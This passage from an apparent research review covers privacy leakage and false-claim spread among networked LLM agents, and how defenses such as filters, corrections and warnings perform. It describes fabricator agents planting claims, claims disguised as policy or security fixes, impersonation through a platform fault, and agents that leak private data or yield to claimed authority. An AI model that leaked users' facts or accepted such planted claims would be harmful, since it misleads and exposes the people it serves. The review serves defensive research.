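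Prompts for particular communities look more promising, because leakage differed so much between communities. A notice in the introductions community could remind agents to describe themselves without identifying their users. Moltbook's agents seem to respond to changes in the site's instructions, but a privacy notice is harder to follow than an instruction to post less, because the agent has to recognize which facts are private.

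### Leakage prevented and useful work lost

| Measure | Effect on leakage | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to disclose, on the forum | 20–79% fewer leaking posts in three models | No set task to fail |
| Instructions to use vaguer wording, two parties | 36% to 32% | Completed tasks fell from 81.8% to 79.5% |
| Instructions to use vaguer wording, more participants | 11% to 13% | Completed tasks rose from 86.6% to 88.1% |
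| Blanket redaction | 96.7% to 28.3% | 79.5% of authorized disclosures lost |
| RECONS | 96.7% to 29.25% | 5.9% of authorized disclosures lost |
| FIDES labels, under attack | All policy violations blocked | Fewer tasks lost than with simpler tracking |

The rows use different measures of leakage, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The harm to tasks is also hard to compare. Blocking an authorized disclosure may ruin a task or have no effect on it, and estimates of the damage vary widely. Ogundoyin and Ikram write in one place that blanket redaction reduced task success in AgentLeak by 30 to 65 percentage points, and in another that the reduction was 4.7 points.

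Using several measures together should help, but probably less than their separate success rates would suggest. If an instruction prevented 79 percent of leaks and a filter caught 70 percent of the rest, only about 6 percent would remain. This assumes that the two fail on different facts, but they are likely to miss the same ones. Some models already protect account numbers while passing on criminal histories and internal notes, and the filter is also weakest on facts described in ordinary language. Limiting access does not have this weakness, so it is the best protection for a sensitive fact that an agent rarely needs.

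All of these measures have to work before the wrong recipient reads the secret, because nobody can take it back afterward. If a filter misses 29 percent of disclosures and a fact comes up ten times, the fact has about a 97 percent chance of getting through at least once, assuming the misses are independent.

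## Tested ways to slow or correct false claims

Unlike a leaked secret, a false claim can be corrected, so defenses can work before or after agents accept it. Epidemic theory gives a rough target for defenses that work before acceptance.

### How many agents have to resist

If each affected agent would normally affect R0 others, but a share p of all agents never accept the claim, each affected agent affects only R = R0(1 − p) others. The claim dies out if R is below 1, so p must be greater than 1 − 1/R0. This threshold is 23 percent of agents if R0 is 1.3, 50 percent if it is 2 and 80 percent if it is 5. Halving every agent's chance of accepting the claim lowers R as much as making half of them immune.

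This formula assumes that all agents are about equally connected. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, show that in a scale-free network, protecting accounts at random fails to stop major outbreaks even when an unrealistically large share is immune. Protecting the hubs works far better, and *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* estimates from simulations that protecting the best-connected 16 percent is enough in one such network.

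The difference is even larger in the earlier invented network of 9,900 ordinary agents and 100 hubs, where a claim passes along each link at a rate of 0.05 and the threshold is about 0.02. A platform that protected agents at random would have to protect about 60 percent of them to stop the claim. Protecting only the 100 hubs, 1 percent of the agents, would raise the threshold above 0.15, and the claim would die out.

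Someone who doesn't know which accounts are hubs can still protect most of them. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* proposes choosing accounts at random and protecting a random contact of each. In the invented network, a random contact is a hub 21 percent of the time. Doing this 1,000 times would protect about 850 different agents, including 88 of the 100 hubs, which is enough to stop the claim.

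Protecting hubs helps much less if agents get the claim from a public store of articles that they can all search, because a single article there can reach every agent. In the simulated web experiment by Yu and colleagues, most of the acceptance came from search rather than from neighbors' messages. Removing some of the fabricators would not help much either. With five honest agents, acceptance was 84.4 percent with one fabricator and 88.5 percent with five.

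### Four defenses on a simulated web

Yu and colleagues also tested four defenses, all on Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network. The 84.4 percent baseline therefore comes from one small model, and the defenses might work differently on the more cautious models. The fabricator stopped before round 5 in every run. The reminder and the labels were in place from the start, while the two corrections arrived after round 5.

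| Defense | Acceptance after ten rounds | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge evidence independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One refutation article per claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels' small effect is unsurprising, because they marked the original background pages as official, and those pages never mention the invented product or band member. To reject the false claim using the labels, an agent would have had to infer that an official page would have mentioned the product or member if it existed.

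The two corrections had a large advantage over the reminder and the labels because they named the specific claim. But they require someone to already know the claim is false, whereas a reminder can apply to claims nobody has checked.

The refutation article may have done worse than the broadcast mainly because agents didn't see it. It competed with up to 30 supporting articles for the three results each search returned, while the broadcast went straight into every agent's messages. A fairer comparison would send the refutation's text to every agent in the same way.

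The last column of the table fits this explanation. With the refutation article, groups still mostly accepted or rejected a claim together, as one would expect if all five agents saw similar search results. The broadcast split many groups, so that some agents still believed the claim while others had dropped it.

### Would a false correction work too?

The broadcast said, without giving evidence, that the platform had reviewed the claim and found it false, and it told agents not to treat or share the claim as fact. Agents may have changed their answers because they trusted the platform or because they were following the instruction. Every broadcast in the experiment was true, so the experiment did not test whether a false one would have worked as well. Sending the same broadcast about true claims would test this.

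Other experiments suggest that models would often accept false notices. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models adopted the same wrong answer far more often when it was credited to an expert or a reference work than when it was credited to the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

Job titles have a smaller effect. Qu and colleagues gave one of six invented peers a title such as "team leader". When the peers disagreed with one another, the title made models abandon right answers more often (20.6 percent, up from 15.6) and correct wrong ones less often (30.4 percent, down from 32.7).

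Agents may be harder to influence when they have a firm rule and a way to check whether it is met. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to press support agents to change accounts without verification. A system message told each agent whether verification had succeeded. Five of the seven models never broke the rule, including some that readily gave up correct answers when a user disagreed. Ministral 3B, a small model, broke it mainly when the customer claimed authority.

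An agent that cannot check a claim may be right to trust the notices a platform broadcasts, but they are only as reliable as whoever controls them. Moltbook can send instructions to its agents, and an early database fault let outsiders write under other agents' names. Someone with similar access to the notices could discredit a true claim as easily as a false one. Digital signatures would help agents detect impostors but would not prevent honest mistakes by the platform.

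### A one-sentence warning and a verifier

A general warning worked better in the debates that Becker and colleagues ran. They added a sentence to every agent's task saying that extra information might be wrong and that the agent should check it against its own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question type. The largest gain was 18 percentage points when the agents voted and 28 when they had to reach a consensus.

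When only one agent had read the false passage, the warning improved results by 6 to 10 points on common-sense questions and, for one model, on moral questions. In the other cases, the two agents that had not read the passage usually outvoted the one that had, even without the warning.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the warning lowered accuracy when the passage was true or when there was no passage. Under voting, the changes in accuracy ranged from −6 to +3 points, and none was statistically significant. Each test used only 98 to 183 questions, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

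The warning probably helped more here than the reminder did on the simulated web because these agents could check the passage against what they already knew.

The second defense was a verifier, an extra agent that read the debate and listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed 2 to 25 percent of final answers but never raised accuracy, and for two models it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 and 8 points. Becker and colleagues point out that its report came after the agents had stated their solutions. They tested it only in debates with one misinformed agent, where the majority was often already right, so the verifier had less to correct.

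### Tracing and blocking claims between agents

The verifier could only advise the other agents. Xie and colleagues built a filter that can stop a message. It sits between agents and keeps a provenance record, which lists where each claim came from, which other claims it depends on, and whether the filter has confirmed it. The filter handles a message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into separate claims.
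2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from them pass, and claims that contradict them do not.
3. It decides what to do with the remaining, uncertain claims. The "speed" setting lets them through with a tag that marks them as uncertain. The "balanced" setting looks up those that come from hubs, and the "strict" setting looks up all of them.
4. If any claim has failed, it holds the message and sends it back with the conflicting evidence for the agent to rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes claims that still fail and sends the rest.

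Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into agent teams using MetaGPT, AutoGen or LangGraph. They stated the claim plainly in some runs and presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix in others. The table shows averages over all these runs. The number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, indicates cost.

| Defense | Final output free of the false claim | Output both free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, clean output |
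|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Filter, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The last two defenses kept the false claim out of most outputs, but mainly by stopping the team from finishing its work, so the third column matters more than the second.

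The averages include the plainly stated claims, which rarely succeeded even without a defense. For the disguised claims alone, the published rates average about 6 percent for self-review and 86 percent for the speed setting. According to the abstract, the filter prevents infection in at least 89 percent of runs, but that figure is also an average. In LangGraph, the speed setting stopped only 58 percent of claims that invoked company policy.

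Detecting a false claim achieves little unless the filter also keeps the message from reaching the next agent. When Xie and colleagues left the strict filter's detection on but stopped it from holding messages, only 3.1 percent of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defense. This version also used almost five times as many tokens as no defense.

The filter needs a knowledge base to check claims against. The researchers built their own for these tests, and the filter could perform much worse on a forum full of personal stories and fresh news. A rumor that Ana had a seizure on a night train would probably remain uncertain. The speed setting would let the rumor through with a tag, which the filter could restore at each step because it keeps a record. Without such a filter, the tag would probably disappear after a few retellings, as other hedges do.

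Provenance records could also help agents count sources correctly. On the simulated web, a record linking the two articles about Project Bindweed to the same origin might have kept an agent from treating them as independent confirmation. Xie and colleagues used their record to find contradictions, so their results don't show how well it would work for counting sources.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. On average, an error had already affected 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 rounds at step 4, and 3.9 rounds at step 6. But this measure counts the rounds before the correction, so a later correction almost automatically gives a higher number. It does not show that agents resist late corrections more strongly.

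### Posting limits and ranking

A platform could also slow false claims by limiting how often popular accounts post. Hu and colleagues did not test countermeasures directly, but they varied who started a rumor and who posted most in their scale-free network. When rumors started with random agents but popular agents still posted most, the claim about a living dinosaur reached nearly everyone, while the other rumors did not spread. When popular agents posted no more than anyone else, none of the rumors spread far. This is only weak evidence for a posting limit, because every agent's prompt already listed all the rumors.

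Researchers also told some agents to accept only claims that others had confirmed or examined closely. Rumors spread less among these skeptical agents, as expected from such a direct instruction. The experiment did not test whether they would also reject true news.

On the simulated web, changing how the search engine ranked pages had little effect on how often the model accepted false claims. Yu and colleagues tried eight other search methods, and acceptance stayed between 82.7 and 84.4 percent. These methods all rank pages by how well they match the query, so they still found the fabricated articles. Ranking pages by reliability might work better, but it would have to keep nearly all the fabricated articles out of the top results. The model usually accepted the false claim when even one of ten search results was fabricated, and acceptance rose to at least 98 percent when five or more were.

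Yu and colleagues also let honest agents publish articles when they rejected the claim or were unsure about it, not only when they accepted it. Acceptance fell from 84.4 to 80.4 percent. Most agents believed the claim from early on, so there were probably few skeptical articles to find.

### Agents that resist errors also resist corrections

An agent that ignores its peers avoids their mistakes but cannot learn from their correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured resistance and receptivity to peers in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that its peers all agreed on a different answer. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that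 it corrects when its peers are right.

They tested six methods meant to make models less conformist. The table shows the effect of four of them on general-knowledge questions, in percentage points:

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect before giving a final answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change an answer only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Add a peer that gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
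| Reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The researchers designed the second method to avoid the trade-off, but it did not. On each of three sets of questions, all the methods except step-by-step reasoning fell close to one downward-sloping line on a graph of resistance against receptivity.

Reflection gains 7.9 points when the agent is right and its peers are wrong, but loses 15.3 when the agent is wrong and its peers are right. It therefore improves accuracy only if the first situation is about twice as common as the second. The first may well be that common in a thread full of planted claims, but this is unlikely in a team of competent agents.

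*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why it is hard to block harmful changes to a model's answers without also blocking helpful ones. Changing an answer is harmful only if the original was right, so a filter would have to detect whether it was. Hu measured how well signals from the models could predict this, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across six model families, the scores ranged from about 0.64 to 0.89. The signals are useful, but any filter based on them will block some good corrections and let some errors through.

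Basta and colleagues separate the two effects using signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right corrections that an agent accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The agent's ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose an agent accepts 80 percent of right corrections and 20 percent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. After a warning, it accepts 60 percent of right corrections and 8 percent of wrong ones. It now looks much safer, but d′ is still about 1.7. The agent has become more stubborn without getting any better at judging corrections.

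Basta and colleagues found mostly the same thing when they told models to change an answer only if rechecking or checkable evidence supported the change. The instruction improved discrimination in only one of the seven models. The pressure came from simulated users rather than other agents, but the result closely matches the one for peers.

The warning in the debates may also have reduced receptivity, even though Becker and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when the passage was true. They measured accuracy on all questions, while receptivity counts only questions that a model first got wrong. If a model gets a quarter of the questions wrong on its own, a 15-point loss of receptivity lowers its overall accuracy by less than 4 points, which their tests could easily have missed.

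The trade-off also affects when a platform should make agents more skeptical. Suppose a false claim and its correction each spread from agent to agent with an R of 1.5, and a warning to be skeptical cuts both to 0.9. The false claim dies out if the warning comes early. But if most agents have already accepted the claim, the warning makes the correction die out, and they go on believing the claim. Removing links between agents has the same drawback, and so does making hubs too stubborn to pass corrections on.

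Agents can improve in both resistance and receptivity when they can check an answer without relying on their peers. Step-by-step reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It had no clear effect on either measure for subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, but an independent rater who knew only the rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

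Many rumors are like short factual questions that require recall rather than reasoning. On such questions, models kept only 17.8 percent of their right answers when peers disagreed, and accepted 94.3 percent of the corrections that were right. They followed their peers whether the peers were right or wrong because they had little else to go on. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) proposes training agents to recognize which peers are reliable, which could help if the agents have an accurate record of how often each peer has been right.

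Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up an answer would work even better than reasoning, but they did not test this. On the simulated web, however, agents came to believe false claims mainly by looking things up. A search is an independent check only if the people or agents spreading the claim can't write to the place being searched.
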